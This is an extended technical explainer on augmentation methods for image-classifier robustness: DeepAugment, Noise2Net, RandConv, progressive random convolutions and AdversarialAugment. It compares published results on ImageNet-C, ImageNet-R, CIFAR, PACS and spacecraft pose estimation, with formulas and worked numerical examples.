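These mixed results bear on a dispute about synthetic benchmarks. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. They call a shift natural if it comes from unmodified images, and synthetic if it comes from altering existing images to test robustness. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped, but it did not always work. The paper that Hendrycks and colleagues dispute, also from 2020 and by the same six researchers, is titled *When Robustness Doesn't Promote Robustness*.

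Part of the disagreement is about how to measure robustness. Suppose that one classifier has 80% accuracy on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, while a second has 90% and 76%. The second is better on the shifted images, but only because it is better at everything, and it loses far more accuracy when the images change. Taori and colleagues therefore define *effective robustness* as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

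where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from a standard classifier with the same ordinary accuracy. They estimated it by fitting a line, on a transformed scale, to 78 classifiers trained without any special robustness method.

A method can have positive effective robustness and still make a classifier less useful, so Taori and colleagues also measure *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes. Networks trained on worst-case pixel changes, for example, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of neighbouring video frames, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. These networks lost less accuracy than expected from frame to frame, but they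 were less accurate to begin with.

DeepAugment passes both tests on ImageNet-R. Its relative robustness is its 6.1-point fall in error. Two standard networks give a rough estimate of its effective robustness. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions, and a ResNet-101 misclassifies 7.1% and 60.7%. DeepAugment's error on the photographs is 7.5%, halfway between them, so its expected error on the renditions is about 62.3%. The actual figure is 4.5 points lower. The same calculation gives about 11 points for DeepAugment with AugMix. A line through two networks is crude, but the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by that much.

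For the clothing photographs, a similar line through ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 predicts that DeepAugment would average about 56.9 on the shifted images. DeepAugment averaged 56.3, so its effective robustness there is slightly negative.

The ImageNet-R result is a valid counterexample to the claim that augmentation cannot help with natural shifts. ImageNet-R counts as natural under Taori and colleagues' definition because nobody altered its images of paintings and toys to test classifiers. Real Blurry Images is a second, smaller counterexample. But Taori and colleagues claimed only that transfer was *often* absent for the methods and shifts they studied. Their natural test sets consisted of newly collected photographs, objects in unusual scenes, video frames and ImageNet-A, with no dedicated set of artworks or blurry pictures. DeepAugment made almost no difference on ImageNet-A, the only natural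 set that both groups used.

The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Hendrycks and colleagues go too far when they call their results "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, because a developer who chose DeepAugment for its mCE would have got a classifier that was better on cartoons but worse on storefronts. Their advice to test every method on several kinds of shift has much better support.

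### Spacecraft, tiny images and drawings

A spacecraft that approaches a dead satellite to repair or remove it has to work out the satellite's position and orientation from camera images. Real training photographs are scarce, so engineers train a network on computer-generated images and hope it will work on real ones. Park and D'Amico (2024), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, used DeepAugment in training such a network, with CAE as the only corruption network. DeepAugment suits the task in one respect, because its distortions mostly don't move the fixed points on the satellite that the network being trained has to locate.

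The training images were synthetic, and the test images were photographs of a satellite model in a laboratory, 6,740 taken under light boxes and 2,791 under a sun lamp. The score is the average error in the estimated orientation, in degrees. Every version of the training also included five randomly chosen handcrafted transforms, and each result is an average over three training runs.

| Additional augmentation | Light boxes | Sun lamp |
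|---|---|---|
| None | 6.49° | 13.18° |
| Style augmentation | 6.16° | 9.80° |
| Style augmentation and DeepAugment | 5.66° | 10.30° |
| DeepAugment and RandConv | 4.84° | 9.22° |
| All three | 4.68° | 8.50° |

When Park and D'Amico added DeepAugment to style augmentation, the error fell by half a degree under the light boxes and rose by the same amount under the sun lamp. Neither change is clearly real, because the three runs with DeepAugment had standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.75 degrees. Adding RandConv, which filters the picture with a single layer of random weights, to the other two brought a larger improvement in both conditions. Park and D'Amico kept all three in their final system, but they did not report results for DeepAugment alone, or for style augmentation and RandConv without it, so we can't tell how much DeepAugment contributed.

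*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) compared five augmentations on datasets of several sizes and found both large gains and serious harm. In this table, "corrupted error" is the plain average error on the corrupted version of each test set.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, DeepAugment | Corrupted error, standard training | Corrupted error, DeepAugment |
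|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.5% | 65.1% | 69.4% | 56.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.7% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 80.9% | 30.5% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.8% | 49.3% | 59.1% | 62.3% |

In the ImageNet row, DeepAugment had the lowest corrupted error of the five augmentations, which confirms the original finding on a smaller network, a ResNet-18. However, clean accuracy fell by 4.4 points, whereas it had risen slightly with the ResNet-50. The row comes from a single training run, in which AugMix made almost no difference (69.34% against 69.37%), although it had helped considerably in the earlier experiments. The shorter training, 50 passes through the data instead of AugMix's usual 90, may partly explain this. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, DeepAugment improved results on both clean and corrupted images.

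DeepAugment reduced accuracy on the tiny images of the two CIFAR datasets, mainly on clean images. On CIFAR-10, clean error rose from 9.8% to 19.1%, while the gap between clean and corrupted error shrank from about 21 points to 13. The classifier became less sensitive to corruption but less accurate overall. Three other network architectures also had higher corrupted errors with DeepAugment on CIFAR-100. Yoo and Yoon link these failures to a lack of distorted images that stay close to the originals.

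Adding AugMix repaired the damage, but DeepAugment contributed almost nothing beyond AugMix alone. With AugMix alone, the error on corrupted images was 15.2% on CIFAR-10 and 42.6% on CIFAR-100. With both methods, it was 15.0% and 43.5%. The near-additive gains on ImageNet evidently do not carry over to every dataset.

DeepAugment lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on PACS from 79.8% to 64.4%, while style augmentation raised it to 83.7%. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The drop is the most surprising result because PACS, much like ImageNet-R, tests whether a classifier can handle a style absent from its training images, so DeepAugment should have helped. On OfficeHome, a similar dataset of everyday objects, DeepAugment lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 44.7%. These figures are averages over three runs, and the losses are far too large to be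 noise.

Yoo and Yoon also tested the classifiers on adversarial examples, against which DeepAugment gave little or no protection. It raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 77.7% to 91.1% under one attack, and lowered the error on ImageNet only from 76.2% to 75.4% under a milder one.

On a new dataset, a drop in accuracy on clean validation images is the easiest warning sign to check. A drop of ten points, as on CIFAR-10, is reason to inspect the distorted images before training further. Smaller drops also deserve attention, since the storefront error rose by only about three points on unshifted images. Only labeled examples of the expected shift can show whether DeepAugment is worth the loss in clean accuracy.

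## Distorting images with untrained random networks

DeepAugment needs pretrained networks and a hand-written list of operations for each one. In the supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues tested Noise2Net, a variant that uses a network with random weights instead. It worked as well on artistic renditions as EDSR and CAE together.

### Four random blocks with a bypass

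Several random layers in a row can easily scramble a picture beyond recognition. Noise2Net reduces this risk by adding a bypass around each of its four blocks, much like the one in EDSR. Block number $i$ computes

$$x_i = x_{i-1} + \varepsilon\, f_i(x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $f_i$ is a small network with random weights, and $\varepsilon$ controls the strength of the distortion. Each $f_i$ is a Res2Net block, a design that combines convolutions at several scales. Written out, the result of all four blocks is

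$$x_4 = x_0 + \varepsilon\,\big[f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + f_3(x_2) + f_4(x_3)\big].$$

The clean image is one term of this sum whatever the weights are. The random terms can still overwhelm it or partly cancel it, so the bypass makes ruined images less likely but not impossible.

Training with Noise2Net goes as follows:

1. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), draw new kernel sizes and dilations for the convolutions. The kernel size is the width of a filter in pixels, and the dilation is the spacing between the pixels it uses. A 3×3 filter with a dilation of 2 uses nine pixels spread over a 5×5 area.
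2. For each minibatch (the images behind one update of the classifier), draw new weights for all four blocks.
3. Draw $\varepsilon$ uniformly between 0.375 and 0.75.
4. Pass the minibatch through the four blocks and train the classifier on the outputs, with the original labels.

Noise2Net distorts each photograph differently in every epoch, whereas DeepAugment reuses the same saved copies. In the pseudocode, every minibatch passes through Noise2Net and $\varepsilon$ is never zero, so a classifier trained exactly this way would never receive an unaltered photograph.

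### A separate network for each image

Noise2Net gives each image in a minibatch its own weights through *grouped convolution*, a standard operation that splits the input channels into groups and applies separate filters to each group.

The default batch in the pseudocode has five colour images, each with a red, a green and a blue channel. The program can stack them into a single input with 15 channels and split the channels into five groups, one per image. The first group's filters then use only channels 1 to 3, which belong to the first image, the second group's filters use only channels 4 to 6, and so on. This runs five different random networks in one pass, and the program then separates the output into five images again.

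With 3×3 filters and three output channels per image, each image has its own 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 weights, for a total of 405 across all five. An ordinary convolution from 15 channels to 15 would have 2,025 weights and would blend the five images. A simple test for this mistake is to change one input image while keeping the weights fixed, and check that the other four outputs stay the same.

The images in a minibatch still share a kernel size and a dilation, because a grouped convolution has only one of each for all its groups. The pseudocode also draws only one $\varepsilon$ per minibatch. Even so, an epoch on ImageNet uses about 1.28 million sets of random weights, compared with about 64,000 for each of DeepAugment's two networks.

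### Does pretraining the corruption network matter?

Hendrycks and colleagues tested Noise2Net with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R and on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

| Source of the distorted images | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| EDSR and CAE | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| Noise2Net | 7.2% | 57.6% |
| All three | 7.4% | 56.0% |

Noise2Net beats EDSR and CAE used together by only about 60 images out of 30,000, so the two approaches are effectively tied. Pretraining is evidently unnecessary for this gain. One plausible reason is that pretraining mainly keeps the picture recognisable, which Noise2Net's bypass does without training.

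However, the comparison changes two things at once, because Noise2Net's network is untrained and also produces new distortions in every epoch. Pretrained networks might do better if they did the same, or Noise2Net might do worse if it used one saved copy of the dataset. A cleaner experiment would run DeepAugment's procedure on an EDSR with random weights.

Using all three networks lowers the error by another 1.6 points, or about 480 images. The pretrained networks may therefore contribute distortions that Noise2Net lacks, although any third source of variety might also have helped.

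Hendrycks and colleagues report no ImageNet-C result for Noise2Net, so the evidence that pretraining is unnecessary covers artistic renditions but not blur, noise or compression. Pretraining could be more important for these corruptions. For example, if EDSR's strong result on pixelation came from its training on low-resolution images, a random network would not have the same advantage.

### Random convolution

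The simplest random network has a single layer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) distort images with such a network in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, and call the method RandConv. It picks a kernel size $k$ from 1, 3, 5 and 7, then draws the weights of three filters, one for each colour channel of the output. Each filter uses all three input channels.

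With a kernel size of 1, the new colour of a pixel depends only on its old colour. Suppose that a pixel has the values (200, 100, 50), a brownish orange, and that the first filter has the weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.8). The new red value is then

$$0.5 \times 200 - 0.3 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 50 = 110.$$

If the weights are (−0.2, 0.9, 0.1) for green and (0.3, 0.4, −0.6) for blue, the other two values are 55 and 70. The pixel turns a dark plum colour, and so does every other pixel of the same orange. An orange cat on a grey sofa becomes a plum-coloured cat on a sofa of some other colour, with the same outline. (In practice the program first rescales the pixel values to have a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1.)

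The weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(3k^2)$. A filter adds up $3k^2$ products, so this variance keeps the variance of the output close to that of the input. The standard deviation of the weights is about 0.58 for a 1×1 filter and 0.08 for a 7×7 filter. If the 7×7 filter also used 0.58, its outputs would be about seven times as large.

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of using the output. One replaces the image with its distorted version half of the time and otherwise leaves it alone. The other always blends the two,

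$$\alpha I + (1-\alpha)\, I_{\mathrm{rc}}, \qquad \alpha \sim U(0,1),$$

where $I$ is the original and $I_{\mathrm{rc}}$ the output of the random layer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the pixel above becomes (155, 77.5, 60).

They also added a consistency loss like the one in AugMix, computed here on three random versions of each image. For predictions $\hat y^1, \hat y^2, \hat y^3$ with average $\bar y$, the total loss is

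$$L_{\mathrm{task}}(\hat y^1, y) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat y^j \,\|\, \bar y\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 in their main experiments.

### How the kernel size decides what survives

A 1×1 filter changes colours but can't blur or move anything. A larger filter mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so it also changes texture. For example, a filter with the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) removes fine stripes with the values 0, 100, 0, 100, because every pixel inside the row becomes 50. The same filter softens a boundary between two wide areas without removing it, turning 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 into 0, 0, 25, 75, 100, 100.

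According to Xu and colleagues, the kernel size sets the smallest shape that the layer preserves. In one of their pictures, a small filter keeps the outlines of individual cobblestones, while a large one distorts the stones too.

They also prove a rough version of the claim that shapes survive. Image patches that look alike tend to produce similar outputs, and patches that differ tend to produce different ones. In a simulation on 1,000 real images, the layer stretched these differences unevenly, by factors ranging from 0.56 to 2.87 among the middle 80% of patch pairs. Some boundaries therefore fade while others become stronger, and an object that barely stands out from its background can disappear.

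The filter size an image can tolerate depends on the image's size. A 7×7 filter covers about a fifth of the width of a 32-pixel digit but only 3% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. Anyone using RandConv on small images should probably start with the smaller filters.

### Digits, sketches and lost accuracy

Xu and colleagues first trained a small network on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and tested it on four other sets of digits, including house numbers and digits on coloured backgrounds. Average accuracy on the four sets was 53.5% without augmentation, 57.0% with random changes of brightness, contrast and saturation, and 72.9% with the blended form of RandConv.

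Most of the gain came from recolouring. Distorting just a tenth of the images with 1×1 filters, which change only colour, raised accuracy to 69.2%. Using larger kernels, distorting more of the images and adding the consistency loss together contributed less than four points more. This is a good reason to try the 1×1 version first, at least for digits, whose shape matters far more than their colour.

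RandConv also helped with drawings. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet objects, it raised AlexNet's accuracy from 10.3% to 18.1%. Training on stylized images gave a similar result (17.6%) but required paintings. On PACS, when AlexNet was trained on the other three styles, blending without the consistency loss raised its accuracy on sketches from 55.3% to 69.7%. Accuracy on photographs, cartoons and paintings hardly changed. Yoo and Yoon found that DeepAugment sharply lowered accuracy on PACS, but they used a different network and training procedure, so the results don't show which method suits the dataset better.

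The consistency loss involves a trade-off. Adding it on PACS raised accuracy on sketches by another two points but lowered accuracy on photographs from 86.6% to 81.8%. The cost was larger on ImageNet with a ResNet-18:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs (200 classes) | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.2% | 33.1% |
| RandConv on half of the images | 83.7% | 37.4% |
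| RandConv blended with every image | 72.7% | 35.8% |

Xu and colleagues introduced blending to protect accuracy on familiar images, but here it reduced that accuracy much more than replacing half of the images outright. This may be because blending alters nearly every image, while replacement leaves half of them untouched. Noise2Net gained more on ImageNet-R, with slightly better accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it used a bigger classifier and no consistency loss of this kind, so the figures don't show whether four layers with a bypass are better than one layer without.

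RandConv is also poorly suited to tasks where colour or texture determines the label. For example, a classifier that sorts ripe strawberries from unripe ones should not learn to ignore red. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about fine-grained recognition, where local texture can be essential for telling very similar categories apart.

Park and D'Amico also tested their spacecraft networks on 25 real photographs taken in space during a mission. With handcrafted transforms alone, the average orientation error was 36.5°. Adding DeepAugment and RandConv, without any style transfer, reduced it to 3.6°, but style augmentation alone reduced it to 2.4°. Adding RandConv to style augmentation and DeepAugment made almost no difference (2.20° and 2.22°). With only 25 photographs, small differences mean little, but the drop from 36.5° is large enough to be some evidence that these augmentations help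 on real images.

### Bright dogs, dark cats and game-playing agents

Random convolution was already in use in reinforcement learning. *Network Randomization* (Lee et al., 2019) placed a single random 3×3 convolutional layer between an agent and its view of a game, and redrew the layer's weights at every training iteration. The agent received the clean view 10% of the time, because training only on distorted views can make learning harder. An additional loss encouraged the agent's network to represent clean and distorted views the same way.

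A side experiment in image classification shows most clearly why this can work. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. It scored 40.3%, worse than guessing, because brightness predicted the label in training but was misleading in the test. The random layer raised accuracy to 84.4%. Random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so a bright dog often comes out dark, and brightness stops predicting the label. Colour jitter reached only 43.5%, probably because it shifts brightness somewhat but rarely inverts it. Converting the images to grey reached 70.9%.

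The gains in games were also large. In CoinRun, where the agent runs and jumps towards a coin, Lee and colleagues trained agents on one level and then tested them with only the background changed. The ordinary agent reached the coin in 34.6% of attempts and the agent with the random layer in 78.1%. The extra loss accounted for only 1.4 points of the gain.

In larger tests with unfamiliar scenery, the random layer outperformed cutout, an augmentation that covers parts of the picture. The success rate in CoinRun was 58.7% with the random layer and 39.8% with cutout. The total score was 358.2 against 55.4 in a 3D exploration task, and 356.8 against 31.3 in a simulated robotics task. All of these tests changed the scene's appearance but not the task, and recolouring should help with that kind of shift.

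Lee and colleagues kept the random layer in place after training. At each step, the agent applies ten random layers separately to the scene and averages the resulting decisions, so its behaviour depends less on a single unlucky draw. Noise2Net and RandConv don't need this step because their classifiers receive ordinary images after training.

### Repeating a small filter

RandConv needs large kernels to change texture, but large kernels also destroy content. *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (Choi, Das and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying a 3×3 filter several times instead. For each minibatch, the method draws one set of weights and a number of repetitions from 1 to 10, then passes the images through the same layer that many times.

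After ten repetitions, a pixel can be affected by others up to ten pixels away, as with a 21×21 filter, but nearby pixels normally have much more influence. In a single row, a value can move one pixel left, stay in place or move one pixel right at each repetition. After ten repetitions, 8,953 routes lead back to the starting pixel, but only one leads to the pixel ten places to the right. A single random 21×21 filter doesn't give more weight to pixels near the centre, so it scrambles the picture much more.

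Choi and colleagues compared several versions, training each classifier on one kind of image and testing it on the others. The figures are average accuracies.

| Augmentation | Digits | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 63.2% |
| RandConv | 74.8% | 67.5% |
| Repeated 3×3 layer, new weights each time | 74.7% | 66.5% |
| Repeated 3×3 layer, same weights each time | 78.3% | 68.4% |
| Full method | 81.4% | 68.9% |

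Repetition helps only if the weights stay the same. Choi and colleagues suggest that repeating one filter gradually strengthens a single distortion, whereas applying a series of different filters adds unrelated distortions that soon destroy the object. This result may not count against Noise2Net, which uses different weights in each of its four blocks, because those blocks have a bypass and Choi and colleagues' layers do not.

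The full method also changes the contrast randomly and adds *deformable offsets*, which make the filter use pixels at slightly irregular positions and so bend the picture a little. It also shrinks the outer weights of each filter by a random amount.

The method usually improves on RandConv, but often only by a small amount. With a ResNet-50 trained on one kind of image, the gain was 0.9 points on PACS and 0.6 on OfficeHome. On digits with coloured backgrounds, the method did slightly worse than RandConv (82.3% against 84.5%). Its clearer advantage is that it avoids RandConv's loss of accuracy on images of the same kind as the training images. On PACS, RandConv lowered this accuracy from 95.4% to 92.8%, while the full method left it at 95.5%.

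Repeated filters made a larger difference in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a picture. Choi and colleagues trained on street scenes from a video game and tested on four other sets, three of them real. The average overlap between predicted and correct regions, out of 100, was 29.9 without augmentation, 30.8 with RandConv and 36.2 with the full method. It rose to 36.6 when they removed the deformable offsets. The offsets bend the edge of a car but leave the label map unchanged, so some pixels end up with the wrong label. Ouyang and colleagues have used shallow random networks for medical segmentation, where the same problem could arise if a distortion moved the boundary of the liver, though changing its shade of grey does no harm.

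## AdversarialAugment: searching for the weights that fool the classifier

DeepAugment, Noise2Net and RandConv choose their distortions without using the classifier, so it may already classify many of the distorted images correctly. For each training image, AdversarialAugment (AdA) instead searches for a small change to a corruption network's weights that makes the classifier do as badly as possible on the network's output. The classifier then trains on that output.

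Calian and colleagues at DeepMind released the method in April 2021 and presented a revised paper at ICLR in 2022. For the revision, they added two corruption networks and retrained most of the CIFAR-10 classifiers with larger batches, which changed many of the scores. The results below are from the revised paper unless attributed to the first version.

### The objective

AdA looks for classifier weights $\theta$ that solve

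$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{2,\phi}\le \nu} L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The image $x$, its label $y$, the classifier $f_\theta$ and its loss $L$ are the same as in ordinary adversarial training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training set. Here $\delta$ changes the pretrained weights $\phi$ of a corruption network $c$ instead of the pixels, so $c_{\phi+\delta}(x)$ is the distorted image.

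The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If a distortion lowers the probability of "lighthouse" from 0.9 to 0.2, the loss rises from about 0.11 to 1.61.

The number $\nu$ is the perturbation radius. It limits the change in every layer relative to the size of that layer's weights:

$$\|\delta\|_{2,\phi} = \max_i \frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2},$$

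where $\phi_i$ holds the weights of layer $i$ and $\delta_i$ the change to them. The norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. Because the formula takes the maximum over layers, the search can't save up its allowance in some layers and spend it all in one. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, count as layers of their own.

The radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.015, so no layer's weights may change by more than 1.5% of their norm. Setting every weight to zero ($\delta = -\phi$) would be a change of 100%.

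Changing the weights of one filter can shift a colour or alter a texture across the whole picture, whereas a search over pixels usually finds a distortion that looks like faint noise.

Calian and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for training on the worst case. Nobody knows in advance which distortions a classifier will meet. If the search covers all of them, a condition called corruption coverage, the loss on the worst one is at least as high as the average loss on those that actually occur. Lowering the worst-case loss therefore lowers an upper limit on the loss in use. DeepAugment lowers the average loss over its own random distortions, which gives no such limit. However, the argument depends on corruption coverage, and the upper limit can be too loose to be useful.

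The more formal version of this argument concerns a classifier with random noise in its own weights, so they also tested the effect of such noise on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with AdA and AugMix. Noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the largest weight in each layer left its error on corrupted images at 8.8%. With 10% noise, the error rose to 31.3%. The theory is therefore relevant to the real classifier only when the noise is small.

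### One training step

For each batch of training images, the program does the following:

1. It adds a random change, within the radius, to the corruption network's pretrained weights. Each image gets its own change.
2. It passes the image through the altered corruption network and the output through the classifier, and computes the loss.
3. It works backwards through both networks to find out, for each weight of the corruption network, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves each weight by a fixed amount in that direction.
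4. If the total change in a layer now exceeds the limit, it shrinks that layer's change to fit.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, for a total of 10 rounds on CIFAR-10 or 3 on ImageNet.
6. It passes the clean image through the corruption network once more, with the final weights.
7. If the output differs too much from the clean image, it blends the two.
8. It updates the classifier to reduce its loss on the resulting images.

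The corruption network does not learn anything in this process, because the search starts again from the pretrained weights $\phi$ for every batch.

Step 3 is a *signed-gradient* step, which uses only the direction in which each weight should move and ignores how strongly the weight affects the loss. Calian and colleagues tried three other ways of updating the weights and got the best results with this one.

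Step 4 is the projection. Take an invented layer with just two weights, 6 and 8, so that its norm is 10. A radius of 0.015 allows a change of norm 0.15. Suppose that the random change in step 1 was (0.0825, −0.1225), which has a norm of about 0.148 and is allowed. The gradient then calls for a higher first weight and a lower second one, and the program moves each by 0.0375. The total change is now

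$$(0.12,\ -0.16), \qquad \text{with norm } \sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.16^2} = 0.20 .$$

The change has length 0.20, which exceeds the limit of 0.15, so the program multiplies it by 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 and gets (0.09, −0.12). The weights for the next round are 6.09 and 7.88. The projection shortens the change but keeps its direction. It treats each layer separately, so a layer within its limit stays as it is.

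The step of 0.0375 in this example follows the published rule of using a quarter of the median allowance across the layers. On ImageNet, the steps are 10/3 times as large to compensate for there being fewer.

Real layers have thousands of weights, which makes the projection much more important than the example suggests. If all $n$ weights of a layer move by a quarter of its allowance, the step has a norm of $\sqrt{n}/4$ allowances. For a layer with 36,864 weights (64 filters, each 3×3 and covering 64 channels), that is 48 times the allowance. Shrinking the total to fit would erase nearly all of the previous change and leave mostly the latest step. Each round would therefore largely replace the previous perturbation instead of gradually refining it, and the exact step size would hardly matter. This is an inference from the settings, and it assumes that the step size applies to each weight,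 as is usual for signed gradients.

If the search is implemented correctly, the corruption network should reproduce the image as it ordinarily does when the radius is zero. With a normal radius, the classifier's loss should be higher after the search than at the random start for most images. If the loss doesn't rise, the gradient may not be reaching the corruption network's weights.

### The SSIM safeguard

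The radius limits the change to the weights, but the same change can affect one image slightly and ruin another. AdA therefore limits the *SSIM distance* of each output, which is one minus the structural similarity between the clean and distorted images. The limit is 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet, so AdA allows more distortion on the larger ImageNet images.

If the distorted image $\hat x$ is over the limit, the program blends it with the clean image $x$:

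$$x_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\,\hat x .$$

AdversarialAugment then looks for the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies the limit. To do this quickly, it measures the SSIM distance at nine evenly spaced values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, fits a quadratic to the distances and solves for the $\gamma$ at which the quadratic meets the limit.

For example, suppose that a CIFAR-10 output has an SSIM distance of 0.48 and that the fitted curve is $0.48\gamma^2$. Setting this equal to 0.3 gives $\gamma \approx 0.79$. A pixel with a value of 100 in the clean image and 200 in the distorted one becomes about 179. The blended image is still clearly distorted, but some of the original shows through.

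The curve doesn't always fit well, so a few images may end up slightly over the limit. The blended image may also fool the classifier less than the distorted image did. SSIM still doesn't measure whether the object is recognisable.

In the first version, Calian and colleagues also used SSIM to choose the radius. With EDSR and a radius of 0.0075 on CIFAR-10, most outputs had a similarity of around 0.99, so the distortions were too slight to add much variety. At 0.015, the scores varied more and were still high on average. Plotting these scores for a few hundred images takes little compute and is a way to choose a starting radius for a new corruption network.

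### Choosing the corruption network

AdA needs no list of operations for each network, so trying a new corruption network takes little work. Calian and colleagues tried four. They took EDSR and CAE, with their pretrained weights, from DeepAugment. They trained the other two, a *U-Net* and a *VQ-VAE*, themselves, with separate versions for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The U-Net learned to fill in missing pixels after they deleted between 2% and 35% of each image. The VQ-VAE is an autoencoder that replaces each part of its code with the nearest entry in a learned list, so it can only rebuild images from a limited set of entries.

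| Corruption network used by AdA | CIFAR-10-C error | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 29.37% | 82.40 |
| EDSR | 15.47% | 79.59 |
| U-Net | 23.11% | 83.51 |
| VQ-VAE | 26.77% | 78.26 |
| CAE | 29.15% | 86.44 |
| All four | 18.49% | 75.03 |

On CIFAR-10-C, EDSR alone works best by a clear margin, and adding the other three networks worsens the result. On ImageNet-C, using all four works best, even though U-Net and CAE on their own do worse than plain training. In the combined version, each network distorts a quarter of every batch, which may reduce the harm from any one network while keeping the variety.

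CAE and VQ-VAE fail on CIFAR-10, most likely because they lose fine detail. In the first version of their paper, Calian and colleagues suggest that this loss in CAE severely distorts a 32-pixel image even at a very small radius. VQ-VAE probably has the same problem, since it also rebuilds the whole image from a reduced code. EDSR and U-Net, by contrast, both have connections that carry detail past some of their layers.

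The errors on individual corruptions support this explanation. Brightness changes are the mildest corruption in CIFAR-10-C, and the plain classifier mislabels only 10.1% of the brightened images. The classifiers trained with CAE and VQ-VAE mislabel 25.9% and 22.6%, so they have trouble even with images that are barely damaged. But on Gaussian noise they make about half as many errors as the plain classifier (26.5% and 25.1%, compared with 49.8%). A classifier trained on images without fine detail can't learn to depend on it, so noise does less harm, but the classifier also misses information that is useful in clean images.

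Good augmentations do not make up for a bad corruption network. DeepAugment and AugMix together give an error of 7.99% on CIFAR-10-C. Adding AdA raises it to 20.09% with CAE and 25.17% with VQ-VAE.

### Results on corrupted images

All the classifiers in this comparison are ResNet-50s. AdA uses EDSR on CIFAR-10 and all four corruption networks on ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | ImageNet-C mCE |
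|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29.37% | 82.40 |
| AdA | 15.47% | 75.03 |
| AugMix | 12.26% | 77.12 |
| DeepAugment | 11.94% | 73.04 |
| AdA + AugMix | 9.40% | 72.27 |
| AdA + DeepAugment | 12.37% | 65.54 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 7.99% | 70.05 |
| All three | 7.83% | 62.90 |

AdA alone roughly halves the error on CIFAR-10-C and lowers the mCE on ImageNet-C by seven points. However, DeepAugment does better on both datasets, and AugMix, which needs no second network, also does better on CIFAR-10-C.

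Combining DeepAugment, AdA and AugMix gives the best results. The program takes images from the DeepAugment training set, crops and flips them, runs AdA with its SSIM check, and then applies AugMix. AdA therefore often searches for the most damaging distortion of an image that DeepAugment has already distorted. Adding AugMix improves every other method in the table. Researchers have since developed its approach further. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant way to make classifiers robust to corruptions, and lists later methods that mix styles, spatial changes and image frequencies.

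AdA's contribution to the best result on CIFAR-10-C is doubtful. It lowers the error from 7.99% to 7.83%, but only because the error on pixelated images falls from 12.3% to 7.7%. The average error over the other 14 corruptions rises slightly. Without AugMix, adding AdA to DeepAugment raises the error from 11.94% to 12.37%.

The two classifiers may also have been trained differently. Calian and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 batch size from 256 to 1,024 between the two versions of the paper, and most of the errors changed. The error rose from 25.17% to 29.37% for plain training and from 12.49% to 15.47% for AdA with EDSR. But the 7.83% error and the errors on each of the 15 corruptions behind it are the same in both versions, so they probably kept the earlier classifier and compared it with newly trained ones. In the first version, its closest competitor without AdA had an error of 8.11%,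 so the lead was small there too.

The gain on ImageNet-C is much larger, from 70.05 to 62.90. Using EDSR as the only corruption network achieves most of this gain, with a score of 64.31. However, accuracy on clean photographs falls from 71.57% to 69.26%.

This gain was also measured on classifiers trained at reduced resolution. AdA requires so much computation that Calian and colleagues shrank the training crops for all their ImageNet classifiers to 128 by 128 pixels, though they tested at the usual 224 by 224. This is why DeepAugment with AugMix has an mCE of 70.05 in their paper and 53.6 in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.

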